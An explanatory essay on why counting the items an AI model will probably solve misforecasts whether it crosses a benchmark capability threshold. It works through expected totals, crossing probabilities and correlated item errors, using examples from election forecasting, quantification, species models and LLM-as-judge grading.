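# Why adding up the most likely result on each test item misforecasts whether an AI model will cross a capability threshold

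## Item forecasts, totals and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. In the simplest kind, a grader marks each item as solved or not solved, and a model's pass rate is the share of items it solves. A threshold is a pass rate, or a number of solved items, at which somebody declares a capability present or a rule starts to apply.

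AI developers use thresholds to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic reported a result for one such threshold in February 2026, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the document of test results that accompanies a release). The test items were 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of bug reports from real software projects. Anthropic included only problems estimated to take a software engineer more than an hour. The threshold was an average pass rate above 50 percent over ten trials, or more than 22.5 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 on average, which was 0.8 below the threshold.

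A year earlier, a forecaster could have tried to predict which side of that line the model would land on by judging whether it would probably solve each of the 45 problems, then counting the yeses. Even if every judgment were reasonable, the count could be far from the likely total, and it wouldn't give the probability that the model would cross the line.

### Three numbers from one set of forecasts

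In an invented example, a benchmark has five programming tasks, and a rule applies to any model that solves at least three of them. A forecaster makes an item forecast for each task, which is the probability that a given future model solves it. The first task is routine and gets 90 percent. The other four are hard and get 40 percent each.

If the forecaster turns each probability into a yes or a no, the result is one yes and four noes. The most-likely count, the number of items whose forecast probability is above one half, is therefore 1. That looks comfortably below the threshold of three.

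Adding up the probabilities gives 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. This is the expected total, the average number of items the model would solve if the same situation played out many times. It is two and a half times the most-likely count from the same five forecasts.

The crossing probability is the chance that the total reaches the threshold. The model reaches three if it solves the routine task and at least two of the hard ones, or if it fails the routine task and solves at least three of the hard ones. If the items are independent, so that success on one gives no information about success on another, the chance of solving at least two of the four hard tasks is 52.5 percent and the chance of solving at least three is 17.9 percent. The crossing probability is then 0.9 × 0.525 + 0.1 × 0.179, or about 49 percent. A forecaster who counted only the tasks the model was more likely than not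 to solve would have wrongly concluded that the model would stay safely below the threshold.

| Number reported | Question it answers | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Most-likely count | On how many items is success more likely than failure? | 1 of 5 |
| Expected total | How many items will the model solve on average? | 2.5 of 5 |
| Crossing probability | How likely is the model to solve three or more? | 49 percent |

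None of the three can replace another. Even the expected total, the most widely useful of them, does not determine the probability of crossing the threshold. If the threshold is raised to four, the five forecasts above give a 16 percent chance of crossing it. A model certain to solve two tasks, with an even chance on a third and no chance on the other two, would have the same expected total of 2.5 but could not reach four.

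### The same puzzle in elections

Election forecasters have had to explain this to the public for more than twenty years. In a US presidential election, each state has a set number of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. States correspond to test items, a candidate's electoral votes to the total score, and 270 to the threshold. The main difference is that states have unequal weights.

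In 2004 Sam Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, ran a website that turned state polls into a probability for each state and then into a forecast of the electoral vote. Readers most often asked him why the map of state leaders sometimes disagreed with the site's headline total. Wang's answer, *Why the map and median electoral vote (EV) calculations do not match*, used a simplified race between candidates K and B in which K wins by taking Florida, Ohio or both. K has a 40 percent chance in each state. K loses only if B takes both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so K has a 64 percent chance of winning the race. But a map coloured by the likely winner of each state gives both to B and shows K losing.

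Both calls on that map are right in the sense that K is more likely to lose than to win in both Florida and Ohio. The map also shows the most likely combination of results, but that combination is not very likely. A few days before the real election, Wang put the chance of the exact map then on the site at 8 percent. In the invented benchmark, the corresponding pattern, in which the model solves the routine task and fails all four hard ones, has a probability of about 12 percent.

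To get from state probabilities to the chance of every possible total, Wang multiplied out a polynomial. For a benchmark whose items all count the same, with item forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

(1 − p₁ + p₁x)(1 − p₂ + p₂x)(1 − p₃ + p₃x) …

where x is only a placeholder. After multiplication, the number in front of xᵏ is the probability that the model solves exactly k items, and adding these numbers from the threshold upwards gives the crossing probability. For elections the exponent of x is the state's electoral vote. In a later account of the method, *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation*, Wang describes using an exponent of one for Senate races, which is exactly the benchmark case. The trick matters in practice because the fifty states and the District of Columbia allow 2.3 quadrillion combinations, too many to list. It also assumes that the states are independent.

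For the 2004 US presidential election, Wang (2004) gave a median forecast of 252 electoral votes for John Kerry and 286 for George W. Bush, which matched the totals that the states returned. A median has half of the probability on either side. The polls had pointed to the wrong winner in one of the 23 contested states, Wisconsin, where Kerry had a 43 percent chance of winning ten electoral votes. Counting only the states in which Kerry was ahead therefore gave him 242. Weighting each contested state's votes by Wang's published probability, and treating the other states as certain, gives an expected total of about 254. On the same figures, Kerry had a 20 percent chance of reaching the 270 votes needed to win.

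One election is weak evidence for any method, and Wang's 95 percent margin was 39 electoral votes either way, so the exact match at 252 owed a lot to luck. Wang's final forecast was 311, because it assumed that undecided voters and high turnout would help Kerry in every state. That one wrong assumption added 59 votes and changed the forecast from a probable Kerry loss to a win.

The puzzle arose again in 2018 with SwingSeat, The Weekly Standard magazine's forecast of that year's US Senate elections. Readers complained that its figures were inconsistent. If each party won every state where the model favoured it, the Republicans would have 50 seats, but the official projection was 51 and the average across the simulated elections was 51.6. The Washington Examiner's *SwingSeat Update* explains that a Republican upset was likely somewhere under the model, but the state varied between simulations,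 with Missouri in one and Nevada or Indiana in another.

The gap arose because Democrats held most of the narrow leads. The model favoured them in every competitive race outside Texas, Tennessee and North Dakota, sometimes only slightly. In September, according to The Weekly Standard's *SwingSeat* (2018), the Democrat in Missouri had a 65 percent chance of winning and the Republican roughly 35 percent. Counting likely winners treats that 35 percent as zero, and does the same in every other state where the Republican was a plausible underdog. Democrats' chances in the races they were expected to lose did little to offset this. In tests on past elections the model had picked the right winner about 95 percent of the time, so it could be expected to get one or two of the 34 races wrong. When a forecaster expects a couple of upsets and most of the uncertain calls favour the same side, there is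 good reason not to report the number of calls as the forecast.

The count can also come out too high. On October 26, 2026, Call the Map's *Senate forecast* (2026), from a small forecasting site, had the Democrats ahead in enough races for 52 seats, one more than they needed for control. Their expected total was 50.9 seats, and the site gave them a 55% chance of control. A reader who saw only the seat count would probably have expected a higher chance.

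British broadcasters have long used the expected total to forecast elections. Kuha (2015), a statistician on the general election exit poll team, describes how the team predicts vote shares in each constituency, converts them into each party's probability of winning there, and adds up those probabilities to forecast each party's seat total. The pollster Focaldata did the same for its final call in the 2024 election. This method gives a sound forecast of the number of seats but not the chance of a majority, and the two are easy to confuse. In *How to predict an election*, a good explainer for a mathematics magazine, Freiberger (2015) says that adding up a party's probabilities in the individual seats gives its probability of winning the election. This is wrong, because with 650 constituencies the sum can run into the hundreds, and a probability cannot exceed one. The simulations Freiberger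 goes on to describe are the right way to estimate the chance of a majority, since one can count how often a party wins one.

### Rounding and independence

Counting likely successes and comparing the count with a threshold involves two separate errors. The first is rounding, which turns a 40 percent chance into zero and a 90 percent chance into one. These differences need not cancel, and the resulting error in the count depends on how many items have probabilities above and below one half, and how far from one half they are. Adding the probabilities themselves avoids this error on any benchmark, because the step is pure arithmetic.

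The other error is treating items as independent, which adding probabilities does not correct. In Wang's two-state example, the 64 percent figure assumes that Florida and Ohio vote independently. If they always voted together, K would win both with probability 40 percent and neither with probability 60 percent, so the chance of winning the election would fall from 64 to 40 percent. The expected number of states won is 0.8 in both cases. A forecaster can therefore have every item probability and the expected total right, and still badly misjudge the probability of crossing the threshold.

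Real elections fall between these two cases, and Senate elections seem to be moving towards the second. Stanley (2026), in *How Confident Can Election Forecasters Be About Who Controls the Senate?*, reports research finding that national forces increasingly decide Senate races, which makes forecasts of control less certain than they look. On the morning of the 2026 midterms, Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, had the Democrats leading in seven Republican-held seats, enough to take them from 47 seats to 54. Four of those leads were so small that a single polling error as large as the one in 2020 or 2024 would leave the party at 50 seats, one short of control. Morris and Marriner's model put the chance of Democratic control at 79 percent.

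Forecasts of an AI model's results on individual items could share a similar error. A new training method might work better than forecasters assumed and improve the model's results on dozens of items together. Item response models imply this pattern because they give each AI model a single ability score. The election record cannot show how strongly results on benchmark items move together, so that has to be measured directly.

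Together, the two faults explain why being two-thirds confident in each item does not justify being two-thirds confident about the total. Suppose a model has a forecast two-thirds chance of passing each of five items. The most-likely count is five, but the expected total is 3.3. If the items are independent, the model has a 79 percent chance of passing at least three, a 46 percent chance of passing at least four, and a 13 percent chance of passing all five. The chance of reaching the threshold is two-thirds at every threshold only if the model will either pass all five items or fail all five.

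A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that models solve about 40 percent of the items it gives a 40 percent chance of being solved. Calibration on items does not guarantee calibration on totals, because the item probabilities can be right on average across many models even if each model tends to do better or worse than forecast on many items at once.

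This makes checking slow. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood note that US state forecasts are correlated, so the results of many states in one election amount to only a few effective observations. The same would hold for many items attempted by one model. Checking also requires item results, which AI researchers often do not publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) objects that every benchmark run produces these results, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregate score. Its public archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Testing item forecasts also requires probabilities that somebody wrote down before the model came out.

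## The error from counting most likely outcomes

A forecaster can work out the size and direction of the rounding error in advance. An item with a 30 percent chance of success adds 0.3 to the expected total and nothing to the most-likely count, so the count falls 0.3 short. An item with a 90 percent chance adds 0.9 to the expected total and 1 to the count, so the count runs 0.1 over. If pᵢ is the forecast probability for item i, adding up these differences gives

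expected total − most-likely count = (sum of pᵢ over items at or below one half) − (sum of 1 − pᵢ over items above one half)

The sum of pᵢ over the items the model is more likely to fail is the average number of surprise successes, or items it solves anyway. The sum of 1 − pᵢ over the items it is more likely to solve is the average number of surprise failures. In the benchmark of five programming tasks, the four hard ones give 1.6 surprise successes on average and the routine one gives 0.1 surprise failures. The difference of 1.5 is the gap between the expected total of 2.5 and the total of 1 from counting most likely outcomes. The formula holds whether or not the items are independent.

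Neither sum can be negative, so the gap can't be larger than the two sums added together. That limit equals the sum, over all items, of the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, which is also the average number of items the forecaster will call incorrectly. A forecaster who expects to call 95 percent of items correctly therefore has a gap of at most five items per hundred. The SwingSeat forecast of 2018 was 95 percent accurate, which limited its gap to 1.7 seats, and the actual gap was 1.6.

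Counting tends to forecast too low a score on a hard benchmark, where most items have success probabilities below one half and so count as failures. It tends to forecast too high a score on an easy benchmark, where most items are above one half and count as full successes. These are only tendencies, because the error depends on how the uncertain items are distributed above and below one half. Suppose a hard benchmark has 60 items at 10 percent, 20 at 70 percent and 20 that the model has no chance of solving. On average, the model solves six of the items counted as failures and fails six of the items counted as successes, so the count and the expected total are both 20.

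### Two benchmarks with opposite errors

The gap can be large enough to put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold. The two invented benchmarks below have 100 independent items each and are mirror images of each other.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Item forecasts | 70 at 30 percent, 30 at 90 percent | 70 at 70 percent, 30 at 10 percent |
| Most-likely count | 30 | 70 |
| Expected total | 48 | 52 |
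| Threshold | 40 | 60 |
| Crossing probability | 98 percent | 3.4 percent |

The count is ten items below the threshold on benchmark A, where the model is almost certain to cross it, and ten items above the threshold on benchmark B, where the model will almost certainly fall short. The count for B is more than twice the count for A, although the expected totals differ by only four items.

These errors are much too large to be due to chance. If the items are independent, the variance of the total (a measure of its spread) is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 17.4 for both benchmarks, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.2 items. On benchmark A the model will solve between 40 and 56 items about 96 percent of the time. The chance that it solves 30 or fewer, as the count predicts, is below one in 50,000. Both crossing probabilities would be less extreme if the model tended to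 solve or miss items together.

The forecaster's predictions on benchmark A are nevertheless the best available. The most probable pattern of results is that the model solves the 30 items at 90 percent and fails the other 70. Its probability is 0.9³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰, or about 6 in 10 trillion. Every other pattern is less likely, but vastly more patterns have around 48 successes than around 30, and those with around 48 together account for nearly all the probability.

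Counting most likely outcomes can also make a forecast jump when little has changed. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 49 percent chance of solving each of 100 items, then hears of a slightly better training method and raises every forecast to 51 percent. The number of items the model is expected to solve rises from 49 to 51, and its chance of solving at least 50 rises from 46 to 62 percent if the items are independent. But the number of items it will more likely than not solve goes from 0 to 100. A plot of that count over time would show a leap in ability, which is one reason to be careful with apparent jumps in scaling curves. Less extreme versions should be common, because as models improve and their chances on a benchmark's items rise from below one half to above it, the count goes from too low to too high and so rises faster than the expected total.

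### Adding probabilities in British elections

The UK exit poll team forecasts each party's seat total by adding up its probabilities of winning each constituency, rather than counting the constituencies where it is predicted to come first. Curtice, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Focus*, explain that if the predicted vote share is 43 percent for the Conservatives and 42 percent for Labour, the Conservatives probably have little more than a 50 percent chance of winning the seat.

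Adding probabilities was part of a new method that the statistician David Firth and the political scientist John Curtice developed for the 2005 election. *Exit Polling in a cold climate* (Curtice and Firth, 2007) describes adding probabilities as a way to account for uncertainty in the projected vote shares. This depends on a sound conversion from vote shares to probabilities. According to the University of Warwick's *Impact of novel methodology for election exit-poll design and analysis*, Firth tuned the conversion in extensive experiments on data from earlier elections, and the exit poll team used the method unchanged in 2015, 2017 and 2019.

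The method has an excellent record. It correctly predicted Labour's majority of 66 in 2005 and the Conservatives' 307 seats in 2010. In 2017 it gave the Conservatives 314 seats and they won 318. Firth warned in 2019 that the exact hits owed as much to luck as to statistics, and that an error of 5 to 15 seats for the main parties is normal.

It is harder to say how much of this success comes from adding probabilities. In 2010 the raw data slightly overstated the swing from Labour to the Conservatives. In *Confounding the commentators*, Curtice, Fisher and Kuha (2011) credit the correction to the combination of the probabilistic seat forecast and a model of how the swing varied between constituencies. In 2017 modelling this variation clearly mattered a great deal. Assuming the same change in party support everywhere gave the Conservatives only 300 seats, so better estimates of vote shares account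 for the improvement to 314.

Focaldata's final call for the 2024 election allows a more direct comparison, because both totals come from the same forecasts. Focaldata had the Conservatives ahead by more than five percentage points in 65 seats and by less than that in another 33. Counting those leads gives 98 seats, but adding up the party's probabilities of winning each seat gives 108. The Conservatives had some chance in many seats where they were behind, as a model does on many items of a hard benchmark that it will probably fail. Focaldata also reported that the most likely winner had changed in 30 seats since its forecast a week earlier, mostly in very close contests. Each change moves a whole seat in a count of likely winners, even if the probability only fell from just above one half to just below.

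The exit poll team checks separately whether a party might win a majority. In 2017 a majority took 326 seats, and the team forecast 314 for the Conservatives. To see how much a different sample might have changed the forecast, the team repeatedly redrew the vote shares at its polling stations and reran the prediction. *Surprise, surprise! (again)* (Curtice, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) reports that 95 percent of the results for the Conservatives fell between 297 and 330 seats. A majority was within that range, so the broadcasters' headline was "Conservatives largest party" rather than "Hung Parliament".

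### Correcting a count of yes-or-no answers

Sometimes a forecaster has only a yes-or-no prediction for each test item, with no probabilities to add. Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem since the mid-2000s, called quantification, which means estimating how many cases in a collection belong to a category. The obvious method, classify and count, is to train a program to classify each case, then count those it puts in the category.

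Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, tested this method on 21 text-sorting tasks, varying the true share of positives (cases that belong to the category) from 5 to 95 percent. The method was consistently biased, and more training data did not remove the bias. When positives are rare, a program built to get as many cases right as possible tends to answer no, so its count is too low. Forecasts for hard benchmarks are too low for the same reason.

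Forman's correction, the adjusted count, uses two error rates measured on cases with known answers. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the program finds, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts. The corrected number is

(observed count − false positive rate × number of cases) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a program finds 80 percent of the relevant articles in a collection of 1,000 and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others. If 100 articles are relevant, it accepts 80 of them and 45 others, for a count of 125. The correction gives (125 − 50) ÷ 0.75 = 100. If 400 are relevant, the count is 350, which is too low, and the correction gives 400. The uncorrected count is right only when 200 articles are relevant, because 40 misses then cancel 40 false alarms. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*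 (2023) gives the general formula for the share of relevant articles at which the errors cancel, and shows that there is only one such share for fixed error rates.

The same correction is now useful in AI evaluation, where a language model often marks another model's answers. The number of answers it marks correct is a classify-and-count estimate of the true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this estimate with an equivalent formula, using the judge's error rates on answers whose correct labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that if the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, the formula's denominator is small and the corrected estimate is unstable. If a judge accepts 55 percent of right answers and 45 percent of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in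 the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

A benchmark forecaster could try the adjusted count too, using error rates from earlier yes-or-no forecasts whose results are known. But this assumes that the rates will be the same for the next model, which seems doubtful. A stronger model solves items that earlier models failed, and a forecaster who correctly predicted successes on easy items may well fail to predict them on harder ones.

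Forman called the alternative of adding up probabilities "ill-conceived" because probabilities that are accurate at one share of positives become inaccurate when the share changes, which makes their sum wrong too. This is a fair warning about the source of the probabilities, since those derived from models that solved 20 percent of a benchmark may be far too low for a model that solves 60 percent. But rounding each one to 0 or 1 and counting the results doesn't fix the problem, because a count based on the same faulty probabilities would match the right total only by luck.

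*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) notes that adding well-calibrated probabilities gives accurate estimates when the mix of cases changes but the probability for each kind of case does not. This would be the case if a new version of a benchmark had more hard items but the forecasts for hard and easy items remained sound. If instead the share of positives changes while positives and negatives each look the same as before, the sum becomes unreliable, but researchers can apply a correction like Forman's to it.

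### Cut-offs other than one half

Ecologists ran into the rounding error when they tried to predict how many species live at a site. Their models used data such as temperature and rainfall to estimate the probability that a given species is present. Many ecologists then used a cut-off to turn each probability into "present" or "absent", and counted the presences. *Stacking species distribution models and adjusting bias* (Calabrese, Certain and colleagues, 2014) lists 23 studies, 19 of which used a cut-off of some kind. The paper shows that the best prediction is the sum of the probabilities, and that counting with cut-offs is almost always biased.

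The bias was usually towards predicting too many species, probably because ecologists often set the cut-off well below one half. A cut-off of one half would tend to give too low a count, since most species are absent from most sites. One study of plants on Borneo used 0.1, and another of plants in Bolivia and Ecuador used roughly 0.01. If 100 species each have a 20 percent chance of being present, the expected number is 20, but a cut-off of one half gives a count of zero and a cut-off of 0.1 gives a count of 100. A benchmark forecaster who answers yes whenever success seems a real possibility would make the same upward error. Choosing a cut-off to match a known accuracy can remove the error for one model, but may not do so for the next.

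The mistake led some ecologists to propose that the models predicted too many species because they left out biological limits, such as a species' inability to reach a suitable site. Calabrese and colleagues concluded that the apparent excess came largely from the way researchers had combined the models. They also found that adding the probabilities correctly performed very similarly to predicting the number of species directly, in data on European trees and mammals and on marine life in the Barents Sea and the Dutch Wadden Sea.

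Both still predicted too many species at poor sites and too few at rich ones. Adding probabilities removed the rounding bias but not the errors in the probabilities themselves. Calabrese and colleagues also warn that the variance formula treats the probabilities as known exactly, so a range based on it alone will be too narrow. A benchmark forecaster should expect the same problem, probably to a worse degree, because the item forecasts are for a model that does not yet exist.

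### Adding most likely dates

Readers of *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario about the development of very advanced AI, raised a related objection. They argued that it gives each step in a series its most likely duration, and that these durations don't add up to the most likely date for the last step. A step can take several times as long as planned, but it can't save more than its planned duration.

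Suppose a project has five consecutive steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking 6 months and a 40 percent chance of taking 24. The most likely duration of each step is 6 months, which adds up to 30 months for the project. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all five take 6 months is only about 8 percent. The most likely outcome is that two steps take 24 months, for a total of 66 months, which is also the average.

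Adding up the most likely durations usually gives a date that is too early, whereas adding up the most likely results on benchmark items can give a count that is too high or too low. The error with durations also depends more on how the steps are related. If all five steps were certain to be quick together or slow together, 30 months would be the most likely total, although the average would still be 66. The objection applies only to the addition, so a forecaster who makes this mistake but also overestimates how long each step takes could still name a date that is too late.

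### When counting is harmless

Counting most likely outcomes causes little error when nearly every item is close to certain. Forman's example is telling German news articles from English ones, which a program can do so reliably that the count will be nearly right whatever the mix. Suppose a model has a 98 percent chance of passing each of 50 benchmark items and a 2 percent chance of passing each of another 50. The forecaster will be wrong about two items on average, but the count will equal the expected score of 50. If all 100 items were at 2 percent, the errors would all run in the same direction, but the count would still be only two items too low on average.

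Counting most likely outcomes is also harmless when the threshold is far enough from the expected total. On benchmark A, the count of 30 is a poor forecast of the score, but a forecaster who used it would still correctly predict that the model would not reach 80, which is more than seven standard deviations above the expected total. A forecaster who wants to know which particular items a model will solve, perhaps to decide which tasks to give it, will make the fewest mistakes on average by predicting success on every item with a success probability above one half and failure on the rest.

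## Errors that items share

Adding up item forecasts gives the right average total even when the items are related. But the probability of crossing the threshold also depends on how much the total is likely to vary around that average, and it can vary much more when the items tend to succeed or fail together.

Two items have a positive correlation if a model that solves one is more likely than usual to solve the other. Suppose that all N items have the same forecast p and that every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the model solves both or neither. The variance of the total is then

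N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent items. Correlation multiplies this variance by the factor in the bracket, which grows with N because each item is correlated with N − 1 others. On a benchmark of 100 items, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance.

The table gives results for 100 items, each with a forecast of 50 percent, and treats the distribution of the total as roughly bell-shaped. The second column gives the number of independent items whose pass rate would vary as much as the pass rate on these 100, calculated as N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) r].

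| Correlation | Equivalent independent items | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of 60 or more | Chance of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 3 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.01 | 50 | 7.1 | 9 percent | 93 percent |
| 0.05 | 17 | 12.2 | 22 percent | 81 percent |
| 0.1 | 9 | 16.5 | 28 percent | 74 percent |

The expected total is 50 in every row. A correlation of 0.1 makes a score of 60 or more about ten times as likely as it would be if the items were independent. It also makes very low scores more likely, so the chance of reaching 40 falls. In general, correlation raises the chance of crossing a threshold above the expected total and lowers the chance of crossing one below it. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident in both cases.

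Because totals are whole numbers, the average should be compared with the point halfway between the highest total that falls short and the lowest one that passes. In Wang's two-state race, K needs one state and wins 0.8 states on average. The halfway point is 0.5, which is below the average, and K's chance fell from 64 to 40 percent when the states voted together. The race looks like an exception only if the average is compared with the threshold of one state.

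A larger benchmark does not solve the problem. With independent items, going from 100 items to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the pass rate from 5 percentage points to 0.5. With a correlation of 0.1 between items, it falls only from 16.5 points to 15.8.

Correlations between items can also be negative, which narrows the spread of the total score. In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, Novak imagines 100 bets that all depend on one hidden variable. Half of the outcomes happen if the variable takes one value, and the other half happen if it takes the other. Somebody who recognised the pattern could easily win or lose all 100 bets, but exactly 50 outcomes happen either way. A benchmark could show a mild version of this if a developer improved a model's programming at the expense of its other skills.

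Even the right correlation doesn't determine the crossing probability by itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model's results on the 100 items are independent, a 5 percent chance that it solves all of them, and a 5 percent chance that it solves none, perhaps because the testing software breaks. The correlation between any two items is again 0.1 and the standard deviation 16.5, but the chance of reaching 60 is under 8 percent instead of 28. A forecaster therefore also needs some idea of why the items are correlated.

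### Calculating the exact distribution

For independent items, Wang's polynomial gives the exact probability of every total without a bell curve. According to the 2004 explanation on Wang's site at Princeton University, it replaced a program that calculated every combination of states separately. The polynomial is much faster because it merges combinations with the same total at each step.

A program can do the same for a benchmark by adding one item at a time. It starts with a 100 percent chance of zero items solved. For each new item, it updates the probability of every total k:

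new probability of k = old probability of k × (1 − p) + old probability of k − 1 × p

The model can reach k solved items either by already having k and failing the new item, or by having k − 1 and solving it. For 100 items, calculating the probabilities this way takes about 5,000 updates, whereas there are about 1.3 million trillion trillion possible patterns of success and failure.

The method can handle a shared error too. The forecaster writes down a few scenarios, such as a weak model and a strong one, gives each a probability, runs the calculation separately in each, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. The item results only have to be independent within each scenario.

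In the example of five programming tasks, the model has a 90 percent chance of solving the routine task and a 40 percent chance of solving each of the four hard ones. If the 40 percent is an average of two equally likely cases, a strong model with a 60 percent chance on each hard task and a weak one with a 20 percent chance, the expected total is still 2.5. But the chance of solving at least four tasks rises from 16 to 23 percent, and the chance of solving at least two falls from 84 to 75 percent. The chance of solving at least three barely changes, from 49 to 48 percent, because the expected total is exactly halfway between two and three.

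### Strength, clusters and common mistakes

AI researchers use "correlated errors" to mean several different things. For a threshold forecast, the most important is usually the forecaster's uncertainty about the future model's overall strength, which disappears once the test results are in. If the model turns out stronger than expected, the forecaster will have been too pessimistic about most of the items at once.

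Items can also come in clusters that share a text, a codebase or a tool. A reading test might ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage could get all five wrong. Suppose 100 items at 50 percent form 20 clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster and none between clusters. The standard deviation is 8.7 and the chance of reaching 60 is about 14 percent. A correlation of 0.1 across the whole benchmark gives twice that chance, even though it is only a fifth as strong, because each item is then correlated with 99 others instead of four.

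Evaluators account for clusters with clustered standard errors, which Evan Miller recommended for AI evaluations in 2024. A standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the benchmark had a different sample of items. The usual formula treats every item as independent. The clustered version adds up the errors within each cluster before measuring how much the totals vary, so five questions about one passage don't count as five independent items.

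In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply the same idea to repeated answers. They asked each of 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, repeating each question about 350 times. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, because 350 answers to one question reveal little about other questions.

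A clustered standard error measures the uncertainty in an already tested model's score. It can be small even when a forecast for next year's model is very uncertain, because it doesn't include uncertainty about how strong next year's model will be.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied whether different models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

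Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These figures show which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong, but not how often two models fail the same item. A common cause, such as similar training data, could plausibly lead models both to fail the same items and to choose the same wrong answers. If models do fail the same items, the order of difficulty is fairly stable across models, which helps a forecaster judge which items a better model will solve first.

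The overlap in past failures does not show how much better the next model will be. If every model solved the items on a 100-item test in the same order, from easiest to hardest, until it reached one it could not solve, any two models' failures would overlap as much as their scores allow. One forecaster may have good reason to think that the next model will solve 62 items, while another thinks it could solve anywhere from 30 to 90. For a threshold of 60, the first forecaster is nearly certain that the model will cross and the second gives it about an even chance, though the overlap in past failures is the same for both. Forecasters have to compare earlier forecasts with results to find out how uncertain they should be about the next model's strength.

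Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment shows that one kind of dependence can be absent while another is strong. Once they allowed for a model's average error on a question, its separate answers to that question were uncorrelated. But that average error accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the typical model's errors, so averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If models had no consistent error on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answer keys changed the errors that models had in common by only about 5 percent, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of those errors.

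The models were small and the task was unusual, so the exact share may not carry over to other benchmarks. The principle still applies to repeated trials, like the ten that Anthropic averaged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but a model that consistently fails a problem will fail it in all ten.

When one model grades another, mistakes that both models make can directly affect the total. Kim and colleagues found that language models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. These grading errors have the same cause, and they all raise the total.

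### The 2016 presidential election

Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight and Wang's Princeton Election Consortium disagreed widely about the overall result of the 2016 US presidential election. Yet, as Novak points out, both had the same likely winner in all fifty states, and both were wrong about Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists FiveThirtyEight's final chance of a Trump victory as 29 percent in one version of its model and 28 percent in another. Wang's site gave Trump a 1 percent chance and Hillary Clinton 99 percent.

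Accounts of these forecasts differ on two details. Novak uses 18 percent for FiveThirtyEight, but The Independent reported a final figure of 28.6 percent, which agrees with BuzzFeed News. BuzzFeed News also says that Wang correctly gave North Carolina to Trump and so missed only four states, but the final map in *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) has Clinton winning the state, after Wang used a different set of polls there to get a more stable estimate.

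Counting the likely winner of each state made the leading forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election look alike. According to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), every model based on polls had the same best guess of which states Clinton would win, giving her 323 electoral votes. Trump won with 306, and FiveThirtyEight had given him a better chance than the other models did because it trusted the polls less, rather than because it read them as more favourable to him.

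The source of the disagreement is easy to see in Wang's method. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explains that the site first estimated a probability for each state and combined them as if they were independent. It then calculated how far the polls in every state would have to move in the same direction to make the race a toss-up, which was 2.2 percentage points on election day. Finally, it assumed a likely size for a polling error shared by all the states, using a curve that gives extreme errors a higher probability than the usual bell curve does.

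With a lead of 2.2 points, Wang's formula gives these results:

| Assumed shared polling error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99 percent |
| 1.1 points | 93 percent |
| 4 points | 69 percent |

In a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium, Wang put the site's assumption at less than one point and FiveThirtyEight's at about four. With four points, Wang's formula gives nearly the same result as FiveThirtyEight's much more complicated model, which gave Clinton a 71 percent chance of winning. So this assumption explains almost all of the difference between the 99 and 71 percent forecasts.

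Wang chose a small number because the comparable error had averaged 0.6 points in the previous six presidential elections, and Wang saw no precedent for a uniform error of five points against the front-runner. But six elections are very few for estimating how large a rare error can be. On election day Wang also published the 93 percent figure, which was based on the larger error of 1.1 points and was still far too high. In *Looking ahead*, written as the results came in, Wang (2016) says the estimate of the shared error was too small by a factor of five.

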